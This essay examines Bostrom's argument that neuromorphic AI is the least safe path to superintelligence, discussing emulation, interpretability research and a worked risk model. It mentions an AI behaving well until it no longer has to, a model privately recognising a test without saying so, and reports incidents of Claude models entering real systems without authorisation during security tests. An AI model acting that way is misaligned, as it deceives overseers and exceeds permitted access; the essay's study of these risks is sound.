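# Bostrom's Argument That Neuromorphic AI Is the Most Dangerous Path to Superintelligence

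## The three paths and what Bostrom claims about them

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that neuromorphic AI, which borrows some features of the brain's organisation without reproducing any brain faithfully, is probably more dangerous than the two main alternative ways of building advanced AI. One alternative is whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's thinking and motives. The other is synthetic AI, which engineers build without copying the brain. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes the argument in about half a page of chapter 14 (pages 244 and 245), with support from two endnotes and a few remarks elsewhere. The argument matters in practice because people who promote brain emulation in the hope of a safer superintelligence might get neuromorphic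 AI instead.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking that matters (page 22). "Safe" refers to what he calls the control problem, which is how to ensure that such a system does what its makers intend. He describes it as a problem of delegation (pages 127 to 129). A sponsor who hires developers has to worry about whether they will serve the sponsor's interests, and ordinary management can deal with that. The developers have the same worry about the machine, but Bostrom thinks ordinary methods fail there. Watching the system during development proves little, because a system capable of strategic planning could behave well until it no longer had to. So its makers need a working method of control before it becomes superintelligent.

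Some methods limit what the system can do, and others shape its goals. One method of the second kind, which Bostrom calls augmentation (page 142), starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent. This could work for an emulated person but not for a newly written AI, which has no such motives to preserve. Its builders have to supply them, which is harder if they don't know how the system works. The ranking of the paths depends on whether the system starts with human motives and how well its builders understand it.

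### What each path copies

Bostrom treats imitation of the brain as a matter of degree (page 28), with emulation at the far end.

Synthetic AI is not deliberately modelled on the brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it "de novo" AI. Bostrom compares it to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings, but he leaves open whether intelligence will go that way or be more like fire, which people first mastered by copying nature (pages 28 and 29). In a September 2014 article for The Conversation, he described the version he would like to see, in which programmers work from first principles, deeply understand what they are doing, and ideally prove theorems about how the system will behave as it grows more intelligent. Plenty of synthetic AI could fall short of this. For example, a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate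 programs, keeps the best and varies them, can produce a program that works without anyone knowing why.

Whole brain emulation copies as much of the brain as it can. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, image the slices, and use software to reconstruct the network of neurons. They would then combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a large computer (page 30). They would have to understand the parts, but they wouldn't need a theory of how the parts together produce thought. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised from knowing why it is organised that way. Someone could in principle know completely how it is organised without knowing why.

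In practice the split is less clean. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers building an emulation need some functional understanding, to recognise which data matter and to test whether the simulation is working. They need more of it if their scanners are poor and their computers slow, because they must then simplify the model and know what can safely be left out (page 33 of *Superintelligence*). At the opposite extreme, a computer too powerful for anyone to build could simulate every particle in the brain from physics alone, without any knowledge of biology. Most participants in the 2007 workshop expected the workable level of detail to lie between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell, which they thought would require scanning at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A wiring diagram alone is not enough. Biologists had mapped the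 connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by the mid-1980s, but when Bostrom wrote they still did not know how strong those connections were, or which ones excite and which inhibit (page 35).

Bostrom defines neuromorphic AI as forms of AI that "mimic some aspects of cortical organization" but fall short of the fidelity that an emulation needs (page 237). In the Conversation article he describes it more loosely, as AI with "elements cribbed from biology". The borrowed element might be the code in which neurons carry information, the way the brain holds structured facts in memory, or a standard circuit that the cortex repeats (page 238). Engineers could combine such pieces with their own methods before anyone had finished an emulation (page 34). Six years earlier, Sandberg and Bostrom had listed "neuromorphic engineering" from partial results among the benefits of emulation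 research, with AI as one of its applications.

The builders of neuromorphic AI must understand enough to pick out a useful mechanism and make it run outside a brain, but not necessarily why the whole system works. Eth points out that this still takes more conceptual understanding than emulation, which mostly requires detail. So the builders of neuromorphic AI are not necessarily the ones who understand least. This does not undermine Bostrom's argument, because he does not base the case for emulation on understanding.

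The line between neuromorphic and synthetic AI is blurred. Bostrom cites artificial neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) as techniques AI took from neuroscience and psychology (page 237), and he allows that a hybrid system might borrow some ideas from the brain without being recognisably brain-like (page 28).

Bostrom uses "neuromorphic" to describe the design of a mind, whatever hardware it runs on. Engineers also use the word for a kind of hardware. Rager and Webster, who discuss the safety of such hardware, describe chips that process information where they store it, circuits that signal in timed spikes as neurons do, and self-assembling networks of tiny wires. Engineers value this hardware mostly for its speed and low energy use. An AI that is neuromorphic in Bostrom's sense could run on ordinary processors, and a brain-like chip could run a program that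 isn't modeled on the brain.

### Telling neuromorphic AI from an emulation

In note 12 to chapter 14 (page 300), Bostrom tentatively suggests a test for distinguishing an emulation from neuromorphic AI. A system might count as an emulation if it has the same values as a specific person or a typical human, or if it has the whole range of that human's tendencies in thinking and valuing. He draws the line there because these properties would plausibly make a difference to the control problem. A machine with human values would therefore pass even if it reasoned strangely, while one that reasoned exactly like a person but cared about nothing that people care about would fail.

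In chapter 2, Bostrom uses a test of ability, whereas the test in note 12 is mainly about motives. As a rule of thumb, a simulation of a human brain counts as an emulation in that chapter if it can express coherent verbal thoughts or learn to do so (note 26, page 266). The chapter even includes a category of "distorted" emulation, which can do most of the intellectual work of the original although its dispositions are in some ways significantly non-human (page 33).

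The two tests give different results for a crude emulation, which is awkward because Bostrom expects crude ones first. In the Conversation article he predicts that the technology will produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before it can preserve a whole personality. Suppose technicians scan an accountant, and the resulting program keeps accounts and talks fluently but no longer cares whether other people suffer. It is an emulation by the chapter 2 test and neuromorphic AI by note 12. If the program had instead lost most of the accountant's memories and much of his arithmetic but kept his attachments and scruples, it would pass note 12 on its values alone. The classification of a "distorted" mind therefore depends on what the distortion has affected.

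The other hard case is a model of a generic brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a "species generic" emulation. It would have the whole range of typical human behaviour and learning, but not the character of any one person. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom compares it to an infant, which lacks an adult's skills and memories but can acquire most of what people normally learn (page 33). An infant has few settled values, so the model would probably have to qualify through its tendencies, such as how it responds to comfort, company or another's distress, and what it comes to care about as it grows up. If those are human, it qualifies, since note 12 expressly includes a generic human being. Eth, who ties emulation to a specific person, puts the same system somewhere between neuromorphic AI and WBE, which seems fair for a mind with human drives but no particular person's history.

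Bostrom mentions that the first human-level machine might come from emulating an animal, such as a mouse or a macaque, and then enhancing it (note 32, page 267). Even if the copy were perfect, the resulting machine would lack human values, so on the natural reading of note 12 it would not count as an emulation.

The choice of test affects the argument as well as the labels. If note 12 applies strictly, every emulation has human values or human evaluative tendencies by definition, and every failed attempt counts as neuromorphic. Emulations then have the better motives by definition too, and the open question is how often an emulation project would produce one. On page 242, however, Bostrom says that an emulation is far from guaranteed to inherit its template's motives. He must be using the looser sense there, in which emulations are more likely, but not certain, to have the better motives.

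### The argument

Spelled out as premises, the reasoning on pages 244 and 245 runs as follows.

1. Imitation can replace understanding. People who build a system from the ground up usually need a reasonably good idea of how it will work, whereas people who copy features of an existing system may not.
2. A system that its builders do not understand is harder to make safe.
3. An emulation shares this fault, because its makers copy biology wholesale, but it may inherit human motives.
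4. Neuromorphic AI has the fault without that compensation. Its engineers could piece it together from borrowed parts with no deep mathematical grasp of the whole, and it would not have human motives by default.

From these premises Bostrom concludes that neuromorphic designs are less safe. In the Conversation article he illustrates the first premise with an exam, where a student who works out the answers is likely to understand more than one who copies a classmate's. He does not state the second premise on these pages. He comes closest in a passage about faster computers on page 240, which suggests that brute-force methods may produce messier designs that are harder to control than precisely engineered ones. His worry about understanding thus extends beyond brain-inspired designs, and in the article he objects to brute force for the same reason he objects to neuromorphic AI.

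The conclusion combines two comparisons, each resting on a different consideration. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI more dangerous than synthetic AI because its builders would understand it less well. Motives do not separate these two paths, since he sees no reason to expect love, hate or pride in a generic AI either; engineers would have to put them there deliberately and at some expense (page 29). Neuromorphic AI and emulation both rely on copying, but he considers emulation safer because it might have human motives. A critic could therefore reject one comparison and keep the other.

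Eth, who accepts the reasoning, draws it as a curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. As similarity rises from zero, safety falls because designs get messier and harder to align with any chosen values. Neuromorphic AI is in this low part of the curve. Close to a full copy, safety climbs steeply because human values are copied too, and it ends higher than it began. The curve is a sketch with no measurements behind it, but it shows the assumption behind the argument, that copying the brain has drawbacks from the start and brings benefits only when the copy is nearly complete.

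Bostrom adds a smaller disadvantage in note 27 (page 301), which is that neuromorphic AI may also lack a human profile of strengths and weaknesses. People could use their long experience of what human minds find easy and hard to guess what an emulation would be capable of at each stage of its development, but that experience might mislead them about a partial copy. The advantage is limited even for emulations, because knowing what a digitised person can do now is not the same as knowing what that person will do after modifications meant to raise performance (page 242).

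### How strong the claim is

Bostrom claims that neuromorphic designs "seem" less safe "in expectation", meaning on average across the designs people might build, weighted by how likely each one is. He acknowledges that some synthetic designs are less safe than some neuromorphic ones. A synthetic system produced by blind search might well be an example, and a neuromorphic system that its engineers understood thoroughly might be safer than most. He also hedges his premises, saying that understanding "may not" be necessary for copying and that human motives are absent "by default", which leaves room for someone to add them.

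The comparison also covers only these three paths. Chapter 2 discusses others, including biological enhancement of human intelligence, and in the Conversation article Bostrom says enhancing people first may be the most attractive route.

Bostrom ranks only neuromorphic AI in his own voice, saying there is "reason to believe" it is the worst of the three paths. The full order on page 237, with emulation best, synthetic AI second and neuromorphic AI worst, is part of a hypothetical case. He asks the reader to suppose that emulation would be the safest route, to show that promoting it could still backfire if the research led to neuromorphic AI first.

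When Bostrom compares emulation with AI directly, on pages 242 to 244, he doubts each supposed advantage of emulation and finds it "very unclear" which should come first, partly because a world with emulations would still have to face the arrival of synthetic AI later. Eth reads him as ambivalent at first and then leaning towards synthetic AI. He does lean that way if we count his reluctance to promote emulation research, but much of that reluctance comes from the fear of getting neuromorphic AI by accident, not from a judgment about emulation itself.

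Readers have reported Bostrom's claim about neuromorphic AI at different strengths. Eth writes that Bostrom posits it is the most dangerous of the three paths. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, says only that getting it instead of an emulation is "probably bad". Bostrom's own wording supports ranking it as the least safe of the three on average, with exceptions.

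## Do missing understanding and missing human motives make it worse?

Bostrom's ranking rests mostly on two premises. The first is that people who copy the brain can get by with less understanding than people who design a system themselves, and the second is that a partial copy would lack human motives. When he published them in 2014, there was no general-purpose AI to check them against. Today's general-purpose AI copies the brain only loosely, but it provides some evidence on both.

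### Copying without understanding

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone could get far by copying the brain without understanding it. In a 2026 debate about emulation research, he gave the example of the 1972 video game *Pong*. He said that even the fastest modern computer can't run *Pong* in real time by simulating the chip transistor by transistor, but a programmer who knows the rules can write a version that runs on almost anything. Neurons are much more complicated than transistors, so Byrnes expects anyone who gets brain-like intelligence running on a computer to do it by working out the logic of the algorithm. If he is right, the builders of neuromorphic AI would understand their system better than Bostrom supposes.

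One reply is that a simulation can work at a level between the transistors and the rules. An engineer could replace each small group of transistors with the logic gate it implements (a component that outputs, say, a 1 only if both its inputs are 1). The simulation would run much faster, and the engineer would need to know what each gate does, but not that the circuit plays tennis. Bostrom has something like this in mind for the brain, since he expects the makers of an emulation to understand the parts but not the whole. The *Pong* example rules out the crudest kind of copying, which he wasn't relying on, but it suggests that the middle route is harder than he makes it sound. Engineers designed the logic gate, so they know what a simulation of one can leave out, whereas nobody knows that about neurons in the same detail.

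Modellers can also use training to fill in properties of neurons they don't know, so a model can work before anyone can explain all of its parts. A computer adjusts the unknown values until the whole model performs well. Lappalainen and colleagues did this in 2024 for part of the fruit fly's visual system, taking the wiring from real flies and setting the unknown values by training the network on a visual task.

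Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that someone may work it out well enough to run something similar on a computer. Even if he is right, knowing the algorithm might not help much with safety. The developers would know how the system changes with experience, but not what it had come to believe after reading a library or what it was planning. Developers of today's AI are already in this position. They wrote the learning algorithm and can record every number inside the finished system as it runs, yet they often can't say why it did something. What the system has learned matters most for the control problem, because any dangerous plans would be there.

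Neuromorphic AI could therefore still be opaque even if the *Pong* argument is sound. But this defence creates a problem for Bostrom, because it applies to every system that learns, whether or not it resembles a brain.

### How well people understand synthetic AI

Bostrom can rank neuromorphic AI below synthetic AI only if the builders of synthetic AI understand it better. On page 242 he says that an AI "might be carefully designed to be understandable", in both its current behavior and its response to changes. He is thinking of competent programmers who care about safety, and he allows in the same passage that a generic AI may be less predictable than an emulation. But companies train today's leading systems instead of designing them piece by piece. Engineers choose the overall structure and the training goal, and then an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until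 the outputs are good, without anyone deciding what any one weight is for.

Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the systems are doing. Anthropic's team used to aim for a complete understanding of the mechanisms, by breaking a network into meaningful parts and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, because a complete account proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

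Difficulty is one reason for the change at Anthropic. Another is that the company needs to know why its current models misbehave, and Lindsey expects people to learn less from the models' written reasoning as the models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description probably contains much of the right information, although the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus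 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Other methods supported these findings. Anthropic now uses such tools for some of its monitoring, but according to Lindsey they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Research on individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, has been more encouraging. Many researchers had given up on reading them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in an open model from Meta adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the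 Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John credited with the fourth Gospel. The contexts that activate the neuron seem unrelated, but its effect is the same in both. They also found that the model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata goes further and proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image-recognition network. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer made sense. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn better, and the legibility was a side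 effect.

If these results hold up, trained networks are less opaque than many people feared. But an analyst who knows what each neuron does may still not know why the system chose one plan over another, since that can depend on many neurons acting together. The results also fall far short of Bostrom's ideal, in which programmers can prove theorems about how their system will behave.

### Which side of the line deep networks fall on

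Today's models descend from the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, a simplified mathematical model of a nerve cell published in 1943, and the perceptron, an early network that could learn. Both are on Bostrom's list of techniques that AI took from biology (page 237). But he defines neuromorphic AI as imitating some of the organisation of the cortex. Little in a large language model comes from the cortex beyond simple units whose connections change with learning, and engineers found most of the rest by trying things out on computers. "Synthetic" seems the better label, though "neuromorphic" is defensible.

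If deep networks count as synthetic AI, Bostrom's comparison between neuromorphic and synthetic AI loses much of its support. He compares the two types on average, and in 2014 someone could reasonably give carefully designed systems a lot of weight in the synthetic average. Now most of that weight belongs to trained networks, which their builders only partly understand. Bostrom could still say that a carefully designed AI would be safer than a neuromorphic one, and few people would dispute that, but the leading companies aren't building carefully designed AI.

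If deep networks are neuromorphic, Bostrom's ranking still holds, but it becomes a criticism of the whole AI industry. Companies would already have taken the most dangerous of the three paths, without any push for brain emulation, and would mostly not have pursued synthetic AI.

A defender of Bostrom might accept the first label and argue that neuromorphic AI would be worse, since it would combine the opacity of a trained network with borrowed circuits that nobody can explain. That could happen, but if the borrowed algorithm is as uniform as Byrnes thinks the cortex is, it might add little that is hard to understand. Researchers could also record everything inside a program copied from the brain, as they can with other software but not with a living brain. Both views are guesses until there is a capable neuromorphic AI to examine. On understanding alone, Bostrom has a better case for preferring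 designed systems to trained ones than for preferring synthetic AI to neuromorphic AI.

### Whether an emulation would have good motives

The argument treats human motives as an advantage of emulation over neuromorphic AI, but Bostrom himself has doubts about that advantage (page 242). Capturing what a person cares about might require a very faithful copy. Even a perfect copy might not be safe, because people can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. The project's managers would presumably choose someone of exceptional virtue, but nobody has seen how such a person behaves after becoming vastly more intelligent, in a completely unfamiliar situation, with a chance to take over the world.

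The fidelity problem gets worse if technicians use training to fill the gaps in their model. A critic of emulation research, arguing against Byrnes in the 2026 debate, imagined a copy that behaves just like the original for thirty seconds and then gradually diverges, because the parts that govern longer-term learning came from a computer's search and not from the person. The critic expects such errors to be systematic. For instance, the copy might not dread things that ought to frighten it, and brief conversational tests could easily miss that.

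In defence of emulation, Bostrom says that an emulation would at least be more likely to have human-like motives, rather than caring only about making paperclips or finding digits of pi. He adds that how reassuring this is depends on your view of human nature. People have long experience of judging one another's characters, and a project could emulate someone who had behaved well for decades. That record is weak evidence about how the person would use enormous power, but there is no comparable evidence about a mind with no human drives.

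These doubts narrow the gap between emulation and neuromorphic AI, but they leave the comparison between neuromorphic and synthetic AI as it was.

### The learning and steering subsystems

It may be possible to copy human motives without copying a particular human. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a picture of the world from experience and works out what to do. The steering subsystem contains the innate drives, and its signals make some outcomes rewarding and others unpleasant. It includes the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger and thirst, among other things.

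For example, a lonely child feels better when a friend comes round. The steering subsystem produces the loneliness and the relief. The learning subsystem learns what brought the relief, and years later it can plan a phone call, a party or a move to another city to relieve loneliness. The need for company is innate, although people have to learn how to use a phone.

Suppose that engineers copy only the cortex's learning algorithm. It still needs an objective, so they supply their own reward, such as profit or a test score. The resulting system might learn as well as a person. It might also know a great deal about loneliness and predict what lonely people will do, but not care whether anyone is lonely. Bostrom fears this outcome, in which a capable mind is built from parts of the brain but lacks human motives.

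Byrnes thinks this is also the easier half to copy. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex intensively, and because its algorithm is fairly uniform, an engineer who understands one patch understands much of the rest. The steering subsystem, by contrast, consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, and he estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate a full catalogue would take centuries, although the groups behind kindness might be a small part of it. Developers have little commercial reason to speed this up, because they can make systems that learn from rewards capable without working out which reward would make them kind. Byrnes says practically everyone in the field ignores that question.

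If researchers reproduced the relevant parts of the steering subsystem, they might be able to build a brain-like AI with human social instincts. Byrnes argues that since people can be nice and can make the future better, a sufficiently human-like AI could too. An AI with the full range of human tendencies would count as an emulation under Bostrom's tentative test, but one with only a few of the kinder instincts would probably still count as neuromorphic.

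The engineers would also have to decide which instincts to copy. If they include the drives behind anger and envy, Bostrom's worry about human cruelty still applies. If they leave those drives out, the resulting mind will be unlike any human mind, and they can infer less about how it will behave from the example of decent people.

Byrnes's critic also asks whether the machine would keep its values as it grew more intelligent and began to reconsider or modify itself. Byrnes replies that people hand the world to each new generation without solving that problem. They can't predict what their grandchildren will decide, and they rely on them to have good dispositions. The critic answers that grandchildren share our values because they are human, and that giving values to a new kind of mind is a different challenge. This answer is strong against an AI with only one or two human instincts. It gets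 weaker as engineers copy more of the steering subsystem, but to do that they would need to know much more about the brain than they do now.

Bostrom seems right that neuromorphic AI would lack human motives by default, and Byrnes gives a good reason to expect this. But with enough deliberate work, engineers might be able to give neuromorphic AI something close to human motives, the main advantage of an emulation.

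### Human text as a source of motives

Bostrom expected that engineers would have to build love or pride into an AI deliberately. Language models learn mostly by predicting human writing, without copying human brains. They can express love and pride fluently, although no programmer wrote a routine for either.

An AI might express human motives without having them. Byrnes describes language models as a low-fidelity emulation of what people already know. This understates what current models can work out for themselves, but it fairly describes how they first learn about motives. Training rewards a model for predicting the next line of a condolence letter or a ransom note, so it has to learn how both kind people and kidnappers write. Byrnes's critic adds that a fairly accurate imitation of people is much easier to produce than a mind that works like theirs and would therefore behave like them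 in new situations.

Developers therefore train the model further to behave as one particular character. On its page *Alignment*, Anthropic says that its researchers "attempt to implement the ideal 'assistant' persona". The model has already learned from human writing what honesty and patience look like, which gives developers an advantage that Bostrom didn't anticipate. But this doesn't guarantee that the model will stay honest and patient when that gets in the way of a task.

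Some recent evidence is discouraging. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported another. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In some of these tests the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic later judged that the models discounted evidence to the contrary. The testers had also deliberately run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so we can't infer much from these incidents about how often models would do this in ordinary use.

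People also explain away inconvenient evidence and hurt others to get a job done, so the incidents don't show that language models lack human motives. They could equally mean that a model picks up human failings along with human virtues, which would be a version of Bostrom's worry about emulations. But they do show that learning from human text, followed by training in a good character, doesn't reliably produce a system that stops when it should.

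Engineers could train a neuromorphic AI on human writing too, and it would presumably gain whatever language models gain from it. Its motives would then depend on its training as well as on which parts of the brain the engineers copied. If most of its later learning came from a reward such as profit, any kindness it had picked up from the text might last only as long as being kind didn't cost money.

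## Why Bostrom hesitates to promote brain emulation

Bostrom thinks funding brain emulation could be a mistake even if emulation is the safest path to superintelligence.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom starts from a principle he calls differential technological development (page 230). The idea is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and to speed up those that reduce such dangers.

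Scientists often reply that holding back research is futile because somebody else will do it anyway. Bostrom remarks that they rarely make this argument when a government offers them more funding. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that technology can provide. Even then, it matters who develops each one and when, since a vaccine, for example, does more good before an epidemic than after it.

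Writers on AI policy have since taken up the principle. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that governments use their control over computing power to favour technologies that reduce risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology once many people have advanced AI, because the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some weapons may be much easier to build than to stop. Supporters of emulation, by contrast, want it mainly as a safer way of reaching superintelligence, so they need it to arrive before the alternatives.

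### How aiming for the best could bring the worst

Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling", which he credits to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, for cases where work on one technology strongly tends to produce another (page 237). The second technology might be a necessary step towards the first, or an application so obvious that someone is bound to try it. Speeding up a good technology doesn't help if the only way to get it is to build a terrible one first.

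Suppose, as Bostrom does for the sake of argument, that emulation would be the best outcome, synthetic AI the second best and neuromorphic AI the worst. Suppose also that synthetic AI will come first if nobody interferes. If a foundation then funds brain scanners and better models of neurons to help emulation come first, an AI company could use the results to build neuromorphic AI before any emulation works. The foundation's funding would then have led to the worst outcome instead of the second best.

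Bostrom says it is debatable how strongly work on emulation would advance neuromorphic AI, because emulation may not need any major new theory. But researchers working towards it would collect a great deal of data on brain anatomy, and he is sure they would greatly improve their models of cortical networks. He thinks there is a good chance this would make neuromorphic AI possible before a full emulation. An emulation is not much use until nearly everything in it works, whereas an AI engineer can use a single good idea right away.

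He also points out how often AI researchers have borrowed from biology. Besides neural networks, his examples include genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, and swarm intelligence, which imitates insect colonies. These are weaker evidence that AI researchers would borrow from emulation research, because few of these ideas depended on a detailed map of a brain. His list of unanswered questions is more relevant, since it includes questions such as how the columns of the cortex are wired, on which emulation researchers would gather data that an AI company would also want.

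The size of the spillover also depends on where the money comes from. If a government took it from the budget for ordinary neuroscience, neuroscience might get no overall boost (note 13). But a funded field acquires people who lobby for more funding, so the eventual push could be larger than the original sponsor intended (note 21).

### The debate before the book

People concerned about AI risk had been discussing this for several years before *Superintelligence*. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. The poll shows little beyond what one group of interested people believed.

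In a talk based on joint work with Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon said that emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but she was most uncertain whether people could make it come first. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (the modelling of how neurons process information). Progress in any of these would also speed up brain-like AI, and she left open whether it would speed up emulation or brain-like AI more.

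Participants in another workshop, held after the 2011 summit, put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built without copying the brain came first. Even so, their tentative best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The deciding reason was that a push for emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. A reader of the online workshop report asked whether the same argument counted against speeding up other kinds of AI, and was told that it did.

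Another reader doubted that neuromorphic AI would come before emulation, arguing that you can know how to simulate a neuron without knowing how to build a mind out of neurons, just as you can have transistors without knowing how to write an AI. Someone replied that neurons, unlike transistors, evolved to produce intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them, and that researchers will be able to simulate its simpler parts early. The reply makes partial copies of the brain seem likely, but a simulated visual system, for example, would still be far from general intelligence.

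Bostrom says that if emulation is going to come before AI anyway, hurrying it would be counterproductive, because a later arrival leaves more time to work on the control problem (pages 236 and 237).

### The second transition

If the push for emulation succeeds and emulations arrive first, Bostrom expects that synthetic AI would still be possible and would ultimately be more powerful. Copies of an AI program could pass skills to one another directly, whereas human minds communicate slowly through language. Designers could also leave out the parts of the brain that helped our ancestors survive but are useless inside a computer (note 23). He calls this later arrival of AI a second transition. If AI comes first, there may be only one dangerous transition, because mature AI would make emulation obsolete except for preserving individual people.

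Note 24 gives the formula for the combined risk. Let p1 be the probability that the arrival of emulation ends in catastrophe, and p2 the probability that the arrival of AI does so afterwards, if the world has survived the first transition. The total risk is then

p1 + (1 − p1)p2.

The formula multiplies p2 by (1 − p1) because the second danger matters only if humanity survives the first. Developing emulation first is safer only if having emulations lowers the risk from AI by enough to make up for p1.

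Emulations might lower the risk in several ways. Salamon suggests that emulations, running fast and in many copies, could more easily monitor later, less humanlike systems. They could also do more thinking for each unit of computing power, so they might design AI from a deep theory instead of by brute force. Bostrom adds that the gap in ability between the AI and its overseers would be smaller, but he doesn't give this much weight because the gap could still be wide. It would help more if the emulations were copies of exceptionally able people.

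The most striking advantage is time. Bostrom imagines a project that is six months ahead of its nearest rival and whose first emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned about safety. If they ran 100,000 times faster than a biological brain, they would have 50,000 years of subjective time to work on the control problem before competing emulations appeared. With enough hardware, they could also divide the problem among many copies of themselves. If the project used its lead to become the world's single dominant power, the emulations could take as long as they liked. In her talk, Salamon similarly calculated that a thousandfold speedup would turn four years, her estimate of the American lead in developing the atomic bomb, into 4,000 years of subjective time.

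The advantage may be smaller than it looks from these numbers. Bostrom acknowledges that the leader might not be so far ahead (note 25). Salamon points out that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so a reckless project could use the same speedup to reach dangerous AI sooner. The emulations might also spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Bostrom thinks the control problem depends mostly on theoretical insight and little on trial and error, but much of today's safety research consists of experiments on trained models. An emulation running 100,000 times faster than a human would wait more than 270 subjective years for an experiment that takes a day.

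Bostrom concludes that the arrival of AI would probably be less risky in a world that already had emulations. But he can't tell whether this reduction in risk would outweigh the added risk of creating the emulations, and he thinks promoting emulation should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans managing the arrival of AI themselves.

### A worked example

Bostrom doesn't put numbers on any of these risks. The ones below are purely illustrative and are not his.

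Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if synthetic AI comes first and 45% if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that p1 is 5% and p2 is 15%. The total risk with emulation first is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15, or 19.25%. That is much lower than 30%, so emulation would be the right choice if a sponsor could simply choose it.

But the sponsor can only push for emulation, not ensure that it comes first. Suppose that synthetic AI would come first without the push, and that either emulation or neuromorphic AI would come first with it. Spillover is the case where neuromorphic AI comes first. If the chance of spillover is 20%, the push lowers the total risk to 24.4%. If the chance is 60%, the push raises the total risk to 34.7%. The push lowers the total risk only if the chance of spillover is below about 42%.

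The limit is very sensitive to p2. If p2 is 25% instead of 15%, the total risk on the emulation path rises to 28.75%, only slightly below the risk from synthetic AI. Promoting emulation then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of spillover is below about 8%. If p2 is above about 26%, promoting emulation doesn't lower the risk even if there is no chance of spillover.

Greater pessimism about AI can have the opposite effect. If the risks of synthetic and neuromorphic AI are 60% and 75%, while p1 and p2 stay at 5% and 15%, the limit rises to about 73%. This assumes that emulations could solve a problem that we would probably fail to solve. If AI is very dangerous for them too, p2 must also rise, and much of the case for emulation disappears.

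The model's most important omission is that a push for emulation may not change which technology comes first. In note 28, Bostrom says it can do so only if AI would otherwise arrive slightly before emulation. If emulation would come first anyway, the push makes it arrive sooner and leaves less time to prepare. If AI would come first by a wide margin, the push does little, except perhaps to speed up AI by stimulating neuromorphic research.

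Under the original figures, if synthetic AI still has an 80% chance of coming first despite the push, emulation 15% and neuromorphic AI 5%, the push reduces the total risk only from 30% to about 29.1%. If the push also speeds up synthetic AI, and the lost preparation time raises the risk from synthetic AI from 30% to 31%, almost all of the benefit disappears.

The model also leaves out other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a superintelligence might prevent if it arrived early enough. It classes every outcome as either a catastrophe or a success, although a world run by badly behaved emulations could be very bad without ending humanity.

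### When promoting emulation would make sense

On page 245 Bostrom gives four conditions under which promoting emulation is most attractive:

- You are very pessimistic about humans solving the control problem for AI.
- You are not too worried about neuromorphic AI, the second transition, or a world in which many powers compete and none is in charge.
- You expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes.
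- You want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

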